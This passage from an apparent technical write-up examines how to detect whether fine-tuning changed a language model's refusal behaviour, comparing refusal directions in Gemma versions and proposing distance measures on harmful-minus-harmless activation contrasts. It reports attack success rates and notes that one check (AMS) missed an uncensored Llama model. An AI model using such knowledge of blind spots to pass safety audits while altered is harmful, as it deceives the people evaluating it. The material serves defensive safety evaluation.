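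The refusal directions differed too. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the directions of the supervised and preference-trained versions fell from 0.80 to 0.72. AMS's second check would flag either version as an altered copy of the other, although both had learned to refuse. One set of attacks, however, succeeded 31.0% of the time against the supervised version and never against the preference-trained one.

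### Distances restricted to a safety contrast

An evaluator could combine the two approaches by applying Procrustes distance only to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. This is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tested it. Pair each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, as AMS does, and subtract the harmless activation from the harmful one. The differences form a matrix C_X for the base model and C_Y for the tuned one, with one row per pair. The restricted similarity is

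‖C_XᵀC_Y‖_* / (‖C_X‖ · ‖C_Y‖)

The subtraction cancels any constant shift and much of what the two prompts share, such as their topic. The evaluator shouldn't centre these matrices, because that would remove their average row, which is the refusal direction before scaling.

This version still ignores rotations. In the flipped-axis example, every row of C_X is (2, 0) and every row of C_Y is (−2, 0), so the restricted similarity is 1. The raw cosine between the matrices is −1, which reveals the reversal. The evaluator should also report the norms of both matrices, since C_Y shrinks towards zero if tuning erases the contrast. Sixteen pairs would be far too few, because with 4,096 dimensions even unrelated round clouds would score about 0.999 after alignment.

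The other option is to measure raw distance along the base model's refusal direction r, by averaging (y · r − x · r)² over a fixed set of prompts. Du and colleagues, and Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, have tested similar measures as training penalties. Using this one to evaluate a finished safety-tuned model is again a proposal. It detects both the flipped axis and a constant shift. Reporting the average signed change separately for harmful and harmless prompts would also show whether the model moved towards refusing or complying.

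Neither distance would reveal a change after the measured layer, which may be why AMS missed the uncensored Llama model. To check for such a change, the evaluator could use the earlier test based on the output head's scores for "Sorry" and "Sure".
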